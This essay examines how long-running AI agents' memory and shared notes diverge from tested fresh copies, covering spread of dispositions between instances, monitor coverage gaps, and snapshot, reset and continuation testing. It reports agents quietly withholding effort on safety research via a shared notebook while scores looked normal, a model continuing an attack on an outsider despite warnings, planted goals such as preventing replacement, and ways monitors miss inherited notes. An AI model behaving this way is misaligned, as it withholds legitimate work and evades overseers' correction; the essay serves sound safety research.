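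Redwood Research calls this the most plausible near-term route to consistent hostility in AI systems, but also "quite unlikely right now", because current models are too unreliable, too easy to notice and too weak at long-term planning. The earlier essay described the risk as speculative and reported no known clear example. The experiments on notes and lessons make it quite credible that inherited text can change an agent's behaviour, but they involved misplaced permissions and shortcuts, and none produced an agent that spontaneously adopted an ambitious goal and tried to recruit others.

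### Why Anthropic expected to notice

Anthropic discussed this kind of spread in its April 2026 risk assessment for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research found no comparable discussion in the documents Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Meta had published for their models.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) accepts that tests might miss misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. To reduce this risk, the company also examined records of real work from an internal pilot. It thought the remaining risk came from changes in how staff use the model, such as a new harness that brings out behaviour nobody has seen. A shared memory that has grown for several months could be such a change.

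A Claude Code session that came across something that made it misaligned could try to influence other sessions by editing code, sending internal messages or asking users to post on social media. Anthropic's main argument is that these channels all carry text, and that automated monitors or employees going about their work read much of it. Anthropic considered secret codes unlikely, because Mythos Preview didn't seem to produce encoded reasoning during training and recent models often struggle to write complex ciphers that a monitor couldn't break. If a large piece of unusual information reached hundreds of instances within a few days, somebody would probably notice it. Somebody might also notice an early attempt that failed to spread.

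This argument gets stronger as more sessions become involved. Suppose each session that reads a strange note brings a 1% chance that a person sees the note and recognises the problem. If those chances are independent, the chance that somebody notices is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

for 300 sessions, but only about 5% for five. They may not be independent, however. If all the sessions read the same file and no employee ever opens it, more sessions add very little.

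According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report describes one automated monitor that reads only what the model writes and another that also reads the prompts. An inherited note arrives in the prompt, so the output monitor would see it only if the model repeated it. The prompt monitor reads a 25% sample of steps in which the model might take an impactful action, and only from the most common coding harnesses. If a note appeared in 20 such steps, that monitor would almost certainly read it at least once (1 − 0.75²⁰ ≈ 99.7%). It might still not raise an alarm, because a note such as "this team prefers agents to act without asking" looks like an ordinary preference. A second filter reduced false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

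*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, which evaluates AI agents, supports Anthropic's position. It includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its task and deceived someone. No agent in these incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every one if somebody had applied it. An incident in which an agent erased the evidence would be less likely to reach the catalogue, but the record of how agents have behaved so far is still reassuring.

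Anthropic also expects a model that attempts serious harm to do so more than once, which gives monitors several chances. If a model attacks with probability p on each of n independent opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is highest when p = 1/n. Even then, the chance of either no attack or at least two is

1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹

which is about 56% for n = 3 and approaches 63% as n grows. Anthropic makes an exception for attacks that change the model's weights or prompts to discourage later attempts. Shared memory offers a simple way to do that, because one session could leave a note advising the others to hold back. The independence assumption therefore becomes weaker as instances share more.

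Goals that spread between instances through the open internet would be harder to monitor. In April, Anthropic considered this risk low because few people outside the company had access to Mythos Preview. It also argued that a goal that returned to Anthropic from outside would be subject to the same monitoring as one that started there.

Redwood Research largely agrees with this assessment for Mythos Preview. Its main complaint is that the discussion seems separate from the rest of Anthropic's reasoning, because the overall conclusions don't refer back to it. It wants Anthropic to ask whether a model's motivations stay stable during deployment, and to treat spread between instances as a separate path to harm. Anthropic listed six such paths in April and eight in August, and the two additions concern rival AI developers and governments.

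The disagreement is mostly about how long the argument will hold. Anthropic relies partly on Mythos Preview lacking the care and strategic skill to plan around its monitors, but Redwood Research expects later models to have both. Better hacking skills would also let an instance alter memory files or servers directly, without persuading anyone through visible text. Some of these abilities are clearly growing. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. But in August the company still judged its models unlikely to be good at evading oversight.

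Anthropic could reply that earlier deployments showed no sign of such spread, so the next one probably won't either. Redwood Research thinks this would be reasonable if successive models were alike, but the abilities that make spread possible change from one model to the next. Anthropic might also argue that misaligned instances would make clumsy early attempts and get caught. Redwood Research answers that an instance with no good opportunity may not try at all, so the attempts could be concentrated where they are most likely to work. This is plausible for an agent with long-term goals, but one that cares only about its current task can't wait for a better moment and might well risk being caught.

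### The shared notebook

An incident in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report partly tests both positions. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, describes several Claude agents working on a controlled piece of safety research involving potentially harmful material. The agents shared a notebook and submitted their results to an automated scoring system. Researchers rarely dealt with them directly and followed progress mainly through scores and summaries.

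One agent became uneasy about the purpose of the work. In its reasoning it accepted that the research was legitimate, but it decided to stop looking for new methods and only refine existing ones. It wrote this decision in the notebook, and other agents then did the same. They kept submitting work, and the scores still looked normal. After three days, somebody noticed that progress was slower than expected, opened the notebook and found the explanation.

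The agents may have influenced each other less than this sequence suggests. They all ran on Claude models, so several might have objected to the same task without reading each other's notes. Suppose five agents each had a 20% chance of objecting independently. With separate notebooks, all five would object in about one run in 3,000 (0.2⁵). If they shared a notebook and always followed the first objection, all five would object in 67% of runs (1 − 0.8⁵). A large difference like this would be good evidence that objections spread between agents, but measuring it requires a comparison run with separate notebooks, and neither blogger's account mentions one.

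The incident is the best evidence so far for one part of Redwood Research's argument, that shared state can carry a disposition from one instance to others. The disposition also spread more easily than the argument assumes. Writing an honest note where the other agents would read it was apparently enough, so the first agent didn't have to hide anything, plan far ahead or want to recruit them. But the incident provides no evidence that ambitious, dangerous goals arise during deployment, because the agent only wanted to avoid one part of a task, out of concern about safety.

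Anthropic was right that the information would be in readable text and that somebody would eventually find it. The incident also doesn't contradict the prediction in its April argument, which concerned hundreds of instances rather than several agents. The weak point was that nobody read the notebook until the work slowed down. If the agents had found a way to keep up the expected pace, the note might have stayed there much longer.

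*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* also describes a monitor that failed for far longer. From May 2025 to April 2026, a classifier for biological risks didn't run on about 133 million conversations that Anthropic used to collect feedback from contractors. One switch had disabled both the blocking and the logs. The failure didn't involve shared memory, but a company can evidently believe it is monitoring a channel when it isn't.

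According to the same account, the incident didn't breach any of Anthropic's defences. The company was concerned that agents had withheld effort on safety research without anyone noticing at first, and that this had spread through the notebook. Such behaviour would be harder to detect if people were less involved, or if agents stopped writing down their reasons. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have observed agents acting more secretively in simulations, changing code and mislabelling transcripts to influence what happened later.

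thezvi is less troubled by the objection itself and doubts that Anthropic should want an agent to agree to such work without hesitation. On this view, the problem was probably one of process and perhaps of trust, and agents need a clear way to refuse openly. That seems right about the first agent, which gave its reasons in writing. But an open refusal would also have to reach a person. The notebook informed the other agents within the three days, while the researchers were looking at scores that gave them no reason to open it.

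Redwood Research's public example is weaker. For a period in 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. Redwood Research interprets this as a character trait that arose by chance and spread during deployment through public posts. A chatbot that reads posts about its own behaviour could pick up that behaviour and repeat it, creating more posts for it to read in later conversations. But a change to Grok's instructions could also make many conversations go wrong at once, without any of them influencing another. The episode also doesn't demonstrate a lasting goal, and it happened in public, where people were bound to notice.

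### Limiting what instances share

A company can reduce spread by sharing less memory between instances. The earlier essay from Redwood Research suggests keeping several separate memory banks, running some instances without memory, periodically deleting stored material, and repeating safety tests during deployment. In the hundred-session example, ten separate memory banks with ten sessions each would have kept the confirmation rule to ten sessions, as long as no session also copied it into the repository.

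Another option is a monitor that doesn't read the shared memory. If an agent were about to change a payment account, this monitor would be more likely to object because it wouldn't have read that the team dislikes confirmation requests. It would also object to some actions that are reasonable given the history it hasn't seen.

The model can check the store for signs of spread, at least early on. Redwood Research points out that a model that was well behaved at the start can help its developers, and that they can almost always return it to that state. But if the instance doing the checking comes to agree with what it reads, it may not report it. A program can avoid this problem by counting how often sessions refer to each entry, which doesn't require a model's judgement. A sudden rise would draw attention to the rule about confirmation on Wednesday morning, but a useful new tip about Redis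 would produce the same rise, so somebody would have to read both.

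## Why does the size of the gap matter for safety?

A lesson can change what an agent does later, whether the agent learned it from its own work or inherited it from other instances. A careful developer leaves some margin for error when deciding that a model is safe to release, so small changes may not matter, but a large enough change can exceed that margin.

### The safety margin

The argument goes as follows:

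1. Developers test a fresh copy and infer from the results that the deployed agent cannot, or will not, do something dangerous.
2. The deployed agent has the same weights but a different state, so it might get different results on the same tests.
3. The inference therefore holds only if the difference is smaller than the safety margin, which is the distance between the fresh copy's score and the score at which the developer would consider the agent too dangerous.

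If T is that dangerous score, the margin is M = T − P(s₀, x₀), and the inference holds as long as

P(sₙ, xₙ) − P(s₀, x₀) < M

The total gap combines the experience gap with the effect of changes in the world. Suppose a developer would withhold any model that completes at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and a fresh copy completes 35%, leaving a margin of 15 percentage points. If months of notes add 5 points, the developer is still right that the model is below the threshold, but if they add 20, it is above it.

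For claims about what an agent won't do, the score is the rate of unsafe actions, and the margin is usually much smaller. In some of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a single note about confirmation raised that rate by far more than any reasonable margin.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, commits its signatories to a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment and for tests that miss some of what a model can do. Signatories must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. Months of accumulated memory could be one of these conditions, but a developer can't choose a sensible margin for it without some estimate of the gap.

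### How a few notes can carry an agent past a threshold

On long tasks, a small gain in reliability can make a large difference to the result. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single error ruins it. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p²⁰:

0.90²⁰ ≈ 12%

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%

If the developer's threshold is 50%, a fresh copy that is 90% reliable per step falls far short, while an experienced copy that is 97% reliable per step passes.

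The experienced copy can succeed much more often by being better at only a few steps. For example, a fresh copy might be 97% reliable on 15 steps of a 20-step task but only 72% reliable on the other five, because each contains a local pitfall like the need for Redis. It would complete the task about 12% of the time (0.97¹⁵ × 0.72⁵). Five notes that bring those steps up to 97% would raise its success rate to 54%.

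Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to work out how many steps H an agent can complete at a given success rate s:

H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% success rate, H is about 7 steps at 90% reliability per step and 23 at 97%. For a weaker agent, the same seven-point improvement, from 50% to 57%, would only extend H from 1 step to 1.2. A few good notes may therefore help a capable model more than a weak one.

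The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects them, but real agents often do. If both copies caught and fixed half of their errors, they would succeed 36% and 74% of the time, so the experienced copy would still be the only one above the threshold.

Errors may not be independent either. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a running total of numbers and planted mistakes in the record of their earlier answers. The more mistakes the record contained, the more new ones the models made, although models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. An agent that avoids an early mistake might therefore also avoid some later ones, which would make the notes more valuable than the formula implies.

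*Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of a threshold that depends on a piece of stored knowledge. The researchers left 13 Claude Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours with no assigned task. Every hour the software cleared the agents' context and restored the island, but the agents kept their notes. The researchers then gave these agents four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 copies with empty memory files. Every agent started in an identical copy of the island, so differences in the world can't explain the results.

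In one task, the agents had to build as many five-block towers as they could. The island had 12 blocks, enough for two towers, so to build more, an agent had to know or discover that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 fresh ones. When the researchers erased every mention of the trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks didn't change.

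Another task was to throw a block onto the island's highest point without climbing. Several agents had discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it mid-jump, which the island's designers didn't know. One agent completed the task in 60 seconds with its notes on this technique and took 19 minutes without them. Designers may therefore underestimate what agents could do in an environment, and they can't give a fresh copy a hint about a technique they don't know about.

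### When the reviewer has no history

Companies can use one copy of a model to check another's work. A fresh copy may be a good reviewer because it hasn't picked up the long-running agent's habits, but it also lacks the local knowledge needed to judge some of the work.

Suppose the coding agent proposes a higher retry limit for payments. The code is correct and the tests pass, so a fresh reviewer approves it. Someone who remembered that a similar change had caused duplicate payments would have stopped it. If the agent instead adds an odd-looking delay to prevent duplicates, the fresh reviewer may make the opposite mistake and reject it as pointless.

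Human reviewers have similar difficulties. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites earlier research on software projects where modules had more defects after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them. This is a correlation, but it fits findings about automated review. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), every automated tool passed far fewer checks than human reviewers did, and the tools rarely raised issues that depend on knowing the repository. In one case, a human reviewer asked for a different way of detecting Google's Colab service because the rest of the code did it that way. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) lists a lack of unwritten project knowledge among the reasons AI reviews give incorrect feedback.

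False alarms can make a review useless even if the reviewer catches most of the real problems. Suppose 2% of an agent's changes are harmful, and a reviewer without context objects to 60% of those and to 20% of the sound ones. The share of its objections that are wrong is then

(0.98 × 0.20) / (0.98 × 0.20 + 0.02 × 0.60) ≈ 94%

Developers who see this many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

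Giving the reviewer the agent's notes would reduce some of these errors, but the reviewer might then accept the agent's mistakes. More material doesn't always help, either. *AACR-Bench* (2026) found that irrelevant material from automatic retrieval was a significant cause of incorrect review comments. A better option is for people to write the important local rules into the repository, as *Code Review Agent Benchmark* suggests, so that a fresh copy can find them without the agent's accumulated state.

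### How a gap grows without anyone noticing

Oxford AIGI uses an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot to show how an evaluation can become outdated. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with known vulnerabilities. It then keeps learning from its users. Security researchers discuss exploits with it for legitimate reasons, so it gets better at them. Users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have a good reason, so it refuses less often. After six months, the original report no longer describes the system accurately, and Oxford AIGI writes that such an evaluation has a "half-life".

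CodeBot learns by changing its weights, but an agent with frozen weights could drift in much the same way if it wrote notes about exploits and recorded that users who claim to be security professionals are usually telling the truth. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues apply the argument directly to memory in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*. They point out that standard tests assume a system stays the same over time and is the same for every user, but memory makes both assumptions false.

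An evaluation stops applying to a particular agent when the gap exceeds the margin. That could happen after a single badly worded note, or never. The term "half-life" may therefore be misleading for memory, because it suggests a steady decline.

It's hard to tell when an agent has reached that point. A new version number usually prompts new tests, but saving a note to memory doesn't change the version number. The EU's code requires developers to update their safety report when a model's capabilities change materially. Its examples are further training, additional tools and more computing power for each task. Accumulated memory isn't among them, although the general wording seems broad enough to include it. Developers must also complete a new assessment before releasing a deliberate change to a model, but a memory store can grow for months without the developer deciding to change anything.

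Each update is also too small to measure. By a common rule of thumb, reliably detecting a change of size δ in a success rate p takes about

n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

test runs before the change and as many after it. For a success rate near 50%, a one-point change requires about 40,000 runs each time, while a 20-point change requires only 100. A company that compares each week's agent with the previous week's could easily miss a steady improvement that would be obvious in a comparison with a fresh copy.

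Memory stores also differ between customers, so some gaps can exceed a developer's margin even when the average gap does not. Suppose that for the developer with a 15-point margin, the gap averages 5 points across customers, with a standard deviation of 5. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them exceed the margin, or roughly 230 agents among 10,000 customers.

Such differences can arise even without different users or tasks. The 13 agents on the island began with identical notes in identical worlds. Eight reached the highest point, but one spent 25 consecutive sessions drawing pictures with blocks and never learned to climb. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that early differences can reinforce themselves, because what an agent has already stored influences what it retrieves next.

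Finally, people complain when an agent gets worse, but few will report that it now finishes difficult work in an hour or has stopped asking them questions, because these changes look like good service. Automated monitors may also miss the change, since developers often calibrate them on the version they tested before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that such monitors can flag things the agent has since learned to do properly and miss new kinds of failure.

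Testing after every update would solve the problem in principle, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn separately for each user. If 10,000 customers each had an agent that updated its notes daily, there would be 3.65 million states to test every year.

### Text can be read, deleted and copied

The best counterargument is that stored notes are much easier to deal with than changed weights. An operator can delete a harmful note, while Oxford AIGI compares removing a harmful pattern from weights to "brain surgery". An operator can also copy the whole memory store into a test instance and run the same test as often as needed. A company could save a copy of changed weights too, but it couldn't read what the model had learned the way it can read notes.

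The island experiment supports this reply. Erasing one technique removed one ability and left the others intact, which is what an operator would want. But the researchers knew which technique to look for, and they erased every mention of it from two files.

Information is harder to delete when an agent writes new memories from old ones. In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) had small language models write memories of long conversations that contained planted secrets, then deleted the messages containing them. Someone with access to all the stored files could still recover 70 of 71 secrets. Some of these might have survived only in backups, which an agent never reads. But 67 were still recoverable when the researchers encrypted each item separately and destroyed the keys to the deleted messages, because the model had already copied the secrets into summaries and lists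 of facts. An agent would retrieve those summaries in its ordinary work.

Ameur and colleagues can prevent this by making every memory unreadable if the model saw the deleted message when it wrote that memory. No secrets survived, but many harmless memories disappeared too. If a memory draws on f messages and the user deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with probability

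(1 − p)ᶠ

Deleting 1% of messages should therefore destroy about 4% of the memories that draw on four messages each, and about 73% of those that draw on 130. In the experiments, it destroyed 3.8% when the model wrote memories from four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. An operator can remove everything by wiping the store, but the agent then loses the knowledge that made it useful. If the operator keeps the store, Chen and colleagues recommend checking separately for copies, summaries and rules derived from a deleted memory.

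The strongest part of the reply is that companies can copy an agent's memory store and use the copy to measure the gap. But the safety argument is about gaps that nobody has measured, so the reply works only for companies that run the tests.

### Thorough tests may already allow for experience

Another reply is that good capability tests give a fresh copy enough help to do at least as well as an experienced agent would. Evaluators call this elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the main methods, including more computing power, better harnesses and tools, fine-tuning, and careful prompts. It also mentions tests in which a model passes if any of five attempts succeeds.

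Extra attempts can make up for much of a gap. The fresh copy that completes the 20-step task 12% of the time has about a 47% chance (1 − 0.88⁵) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, close to the experienced copy's 54% chance in one. An agent can also learn a lot during a test. On the island, fresh and experienced agents built equally tall towers, possibly because an hour was long enough to learn how.

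However, extra attempts do little to help an agent that lacks a fact it can't discover during the test, because all five attempts will probably fail for the same reason. How well this reply works therefore depends on the danger being tested. It is fairly convincing for tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, since much of the relevant knowledge is general and local facts about a company add little. It is much less so for tests of whether an agent could sabotage its employer's systems, because knowing which server has no alerts would help the agent a great deal.

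Elicitation also mainly tests what an agent can do. Testing a fresh copy with more computing power won't reveal that a long-running agent has stopped asking for confirmation, because the fresh copy doesn't have the note that caused the change. According to the Future of Life Institute, the EU's code requires tests to match a model's expected use. For an agent that will work for months, this could reasonably include testing it with a full memory store.

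### Memory often fails to help

Many of the measured gaps are small or negative, so we should not assume that every long-running agent is more capable than its fresh copy. But a safety margin has to cover the agents with the largest gaps, and an average near zero can include some very large ones. Companies may also clear or switch off memory that makes their agents worse and keep memory that works well. The agents that stay in use would then have larger gaps than the experiments suggest.

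A negative gap may also be temporary. One of the island agents had wrongly noted that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. It was among the weakest tower builders, although it knew how to create extra blocks. When the researchers erased the false belief, its towers became significantly taller. An evaluator who tested this agent before the correction would have underestimated what it could do afterwards.

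A drop in performance does not make an agent safer. An agent that loses half its notes still has access to the company's servers, and the missing notes may include the one that identifies a database it must never change.

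## How can an agent be tested together with its history?

A company can find out whether a long-running agent has exceeded its safety margin only by running the agent with its accumulated state. Testers can copy a real agent's state, compare the agent with a copy whose memory has been wiped, construct an artificial history, or start a model partway through misconduct and see whether it stops.

### What developers and evaluators test now

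Developers already start some tests from a history. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra write a new one. A monitor flagged 34 of the new turns for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

These runs begin with a real, populated context, but each covers only one turn, and a mix of other models produced the original conversations. The test therefore shows how Astra continues another model's work, which is useful to know before an upgrade, but not what Astra does after three months of reading its own notes.

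The card also covers dots, OpenAI's always-on agents. In one test, a dot works through an initial task, five or ten related tasks and a final task in the same persistent environment, while the limits of its authority often change without notice. OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the runs with five intervening tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. The flagged runs contained moderate violations, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks, but no severe ones.

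Longer runs also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If every task carried the same risk and a violation in any of them counted, a rate of 8.6% over seven tasks would imply

1 − (1 − 0.086)^(12/7) ≈ 14.3%

over twelve. The observed rate is higher, so the accumulated history may have made later tasks riskier. A version that wiped the dot's memory before the final task would test this directly.

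OpenAI also gave Astra simulated deadlines of up to a year, with a clock and a tool for waiting. Astra continued despite a warning in 17.2% of runs with a four-minute deadline and 15.0% of runs with a one-year deadline. But a longer deadline doesn't give the agent more experience, so this is weak evidence about an agent that has actually worked for a year.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) starts some tests partway through a job. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises that open with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Claude Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Because every exercise included a summary, the results don't show how much it affected these rates.

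Evaluators also work from records of real incidents. Anthropic has replayed its own transcripts, and UK AISI is sharing its transcripts with METR for independent review. None of these tests runs an agent on the same tasks both with its months-old memory and with an empty one.

### Branching from a snapshot

A snapshot is a saved copy of an agent's state at one moment. To test the coding agent from a snapshot, its company would:

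1. copy everything the harness keeps, including the memory store, skills, summaries and current context, along with the repository and server settings that the notes refer to;
2. load the copies into an isolated environment and replace any tool that could affect the real company with a simulated one;
3. give the agent a task and record what it does;
4. delete everything the run wrote, restore the snapshot and repeat.

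The company has to save snapshots of the agent as it runs. Anthropic's hosted service guarantees to keep old versions of a memory document for only 30 days, so a team that decides to start testing in week 12 may not be able to reconstruct the agent's memory from week 4.

UK AISI used this kind of branching to investigate an incident in July 2026. During a hacking exercise, Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues compacted the transcript at the point where the model was about to submit the code. They then edited the summary and let the model continue for up to 50 turns with simulated tools.

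The edits inserted as many as 16 clarifications that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. With about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The coding agent's company could do the same by deleting only the note about confirmation from the week-12 snapshot and checking whether the agent starts asking again.

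Small samples give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Three failures in 25 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 31%. The starting point was also not an exact copy of the model's state, because the original summary misleadingly called real people "personas" and the researchers replaced this with neutral wording.

### Matched resets

A run from a snapshot shows how an agent behaves, but not how much its history affects that behavior. To measure the effect, a tester needs a matched reset, a second run that is identical except that the agent's own state has been wiped.

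The reset twin still has the repository, so if the agent has left advice to itself in ordinary project files, both copies can read it. The gap between them will then understate the agent's full influence on its successors. An additional run in the week-0 repository would help reveal this.

### A small design for the coding agent

Suppose the company saves snapshots at weeks 0, 4 and 12 and writes 50 tasks. Some depend on local facts, some involve unfamiliar work, and ten include an action that the agent should confirm first. The company runs each task four times from each snapshot and four times from a reset twin in the same copy of the company's systems, for a total of

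50 tasks × 4 repeats × 2 copies × 3 snapshots = 1,200 runs

Here are some invented success rates.

| Week | With accumulated state | Reset twin | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 40% | +1 |
| 4 | 54% | 42% | +12 |
| 12 | 58% | 48% | +10 |

At week 0 the two copies are identical, so a large gap between their scores would point to a fault in the test. By week 12 the agent's score has risen by 17 points. But the reset twin's score has also risen by 8 points, perhaps because the repository now has better documentation and test scripts, so experience accounts for only about 9 of the agent's 17 points.

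A safety decision should use the whole 17-point rise, because an ability is just as dangerous if the agent got it from the repository. If a developer had allowed a 15-point margin, the best estimate of the rise would exceed it.

To judge the uncertainty, the company should compare the two copies task by task, since some tasks are much harder than others. Let dᵢ be the agent's pass rate on task i minus the twin's. The gap is the average of these differences, and its 95% interval is approximately

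mean(d) ± 2.01 × SD(d) / √50

where SD is the standard deviation. If SD(d) is 30 points, the interval is 8.5 points either side of the estimate. The week-12 gap could then be anything from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. The agent's notes probably help, but the fall from 12 to 10 points since week 4 means nothing, because the uncertainty in that change is about 12 points if the errors at the two weeks are independent.

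Repeating the same tasks narrows the interval only to a limit. If a third of the variance in d comes from real differences between tasks, even unlimited repeats would leave an uncertainty of 4.9 points. To reduce it further, the company needs more tasks.

The average can also hide the most important result. If the agent skipped confirmation in 18 of its 40 runs on the ten tasks that require it, and its twin skipped it in only one, that difference would matter far more than a 10-point gain in success rate.

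Rare events need a different approach. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received a serious flag about once in 1,600 tasks. At that rate, 200 runs would contain no serious flags about 88% of the time.

### Constructed histories

Before release there is no deployed agent to copy, so testers have to make a history. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, did so with pairs of sessions:

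1. In the first session, a system prompt gives the agent a harmful goal, such as preventing its own replacement. The agent can't act on the goal, but it can write to its memory.
2. In the second session, an agent with a normal prompt inherits that memory. It gets an unrelated task in an environment where the harmful action is possible.
3. Software checks whether the second agent makes the specific tool call that would carry out the goal.
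4. A control repeats both sessions with a normal prompt in the first.

In one scenario, a bank customer's unusual payments had an innocent explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro froze the account in 7 of 8 runs with the inherited memory and in none of the 8 control runs. Across 20 scenarios and ten models, the second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs. The rate was 18% when the first agent's prompt described only its values, not a goal. No control run led to the harmful action.

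The control shows that the misaligned prompt in the first session caused the action in the second. But the percentages don't estimate how often this would happen in real use, because Das and colleagues gave the first agent its motives and ran an automated search for prompts that produced the behaviour.

They also tested whether inherited goals fade, by running up to 100 unrelated sessions between writing the note and testing its effect, in ten combinations of model and scenario. Memory grew substantially in eight of these, and in five of the eight the goal remained almost as effective as when it was new. In one of the others, the agent in the eleventh session recognised the note as hostile and wrote a warning, after which later agents stopped acting on the note. Waiting for a bad note to be buried under other memories is therefore an unreliable defence.

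Constructed histories contain no customer data, and testers can give the same history to many models. However, these histories include only the problems that testers thought of. A tester might well write a note with an obviously harmful goal but never think of one from a developer who was tired of confirming file deletions.

### Continuation tests

A continuation test starts with misconduct already under way. The tester inserts a history of that misconduct into the model's context as if it were the model's own work, a technique called prefilling. The tester then records whether the model continues, quietly stops, or reports what happened.

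*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind with 500 synthetic transcripts. The rationale is that a well-aligned model should always abandon serious misconduct, even after starting it. To pass consistently, a misaligned model would have to distinguish inserted histories from its real misconduct, always report the inserted ones, and never accidentally report the real misconduct. This makes the test hard to cheat, though cheating gets easier as models get better at recognising inserted text.

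UK AISI looks for sabotage of AI safety research using ordinary tests, which measure how often a model starts misconduct, and continuation tests, which measure whether it stops once misconduct has begun. It found no model that started sabotage unprompted, but it described its continuation results as needing close attention. A model that rarely starts misconduct could still do a lot of damage if it keeps going once it has started.

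Järviniemi and colleagues' investigation of the July incident, published in November, was also a continuation test. Of 2,250 runs across ten models, 42% continued the attack or prepared to do so. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued it, but more often considered in its reasoning that this might be an alignment test. The researchers can't tell how much of the improvement reflects better alignment.

Testers can also vary how the misconduct reaches the model. For the coding agent, they could put the same bad advice in:

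- the transcript of the current session;
- a compaction summary;
- a memory file;
- a comment in shared code;
- a message from another agent;
- a web page.

A transcript exposes the model to the advice most directly, while a memory file or code comment is closer to how a new session would normally encounter it. The choice of format can change the result. On one matched set of scenarios and models, Das and colleagues found that harmful goals passed to the next agent in 71% of runs through memory and 11% through ordinary files. The harness loaded the memory automatically, but the agent had to find and open the right file.

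A high continuation rate still needs careful interpretation. The model did not choose to start the misconduct, and it may continue because it is good at staying in an established role. The test also doesn't estimate how often a real agent would end up in that situation.

### Obstacles to realistic tests

Real snapshots contain customers' names, passwords and private messages. For the July incident, a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could analyse the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group had redacted versions. Redaction can remove details that an agent relies on. OpenAI used its own staff's tasks for its simulation, but warns that internal use differs from external use. Each customer could instead run the tests on its own systems and send the developer only the scores.

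There are also too many stores to test them all. Suppose 2.3% of customers' agents exceed the margin, as in the earlier example. A random sample of 30 stores would include none of those agents' stores about half the time (0.977³⁰ ≈ 0.50), and a sample of about 130 would be needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. With 400 runs for each store and its twin, that is 52,000 runs. OpenAI simulated about that many tasks for Astra, although a complete task costs much more than a single turn. Developers with less money could start with the agents that have the widest permissions.

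Testing an agent can change its memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues avoided this with read-only snapshots, but an agent with read-only memory cannot correct a stale note as it works. Testers can avoid both problems by giving the agent a writable copy of its memory and deleting the copy after each run. If test sessions are saved to the live memory, the agent may learn what tests look like. Oxford AIGI raises the same concern about models that update their weights while evaluators test them.

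Models may also recognise an artificial history. OpenAI gave a judge model pairs of Codex runs, one original and one simulated, and asked it which was real. The judge picked Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick it 50% of the time. Astra's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though other models had produced much of that traffic. In 89% of runs in UK AISI's hacking exercises, Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated.

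Test environments can be made more realistic. UK AISI built a harness that imitates Claude Code, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* reports that none of the models tested could reliably distinguish runs in this harness from real use. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that, in 74% of comparisons, these runs seemed less like a test than runs from the standard version of Petri, an automated auditing tool. Imitating months of memory would be harder because many small details would have to agree with one another and with the repository.

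Some researchers, including Das and colleagues, discard any run in which the model mentions a test. This can bias the result in either direction, because a model might behave better if it suspects a test of its alignment, or worse if it believes nobody real can get hurt. It is safer to report the results both with and without those runs. OpenAI did this for serious flags and found that Astra had 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol in all runs, and about 57% fewer when neither model had mentioned a test.

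### Retesting, logs and drift limits

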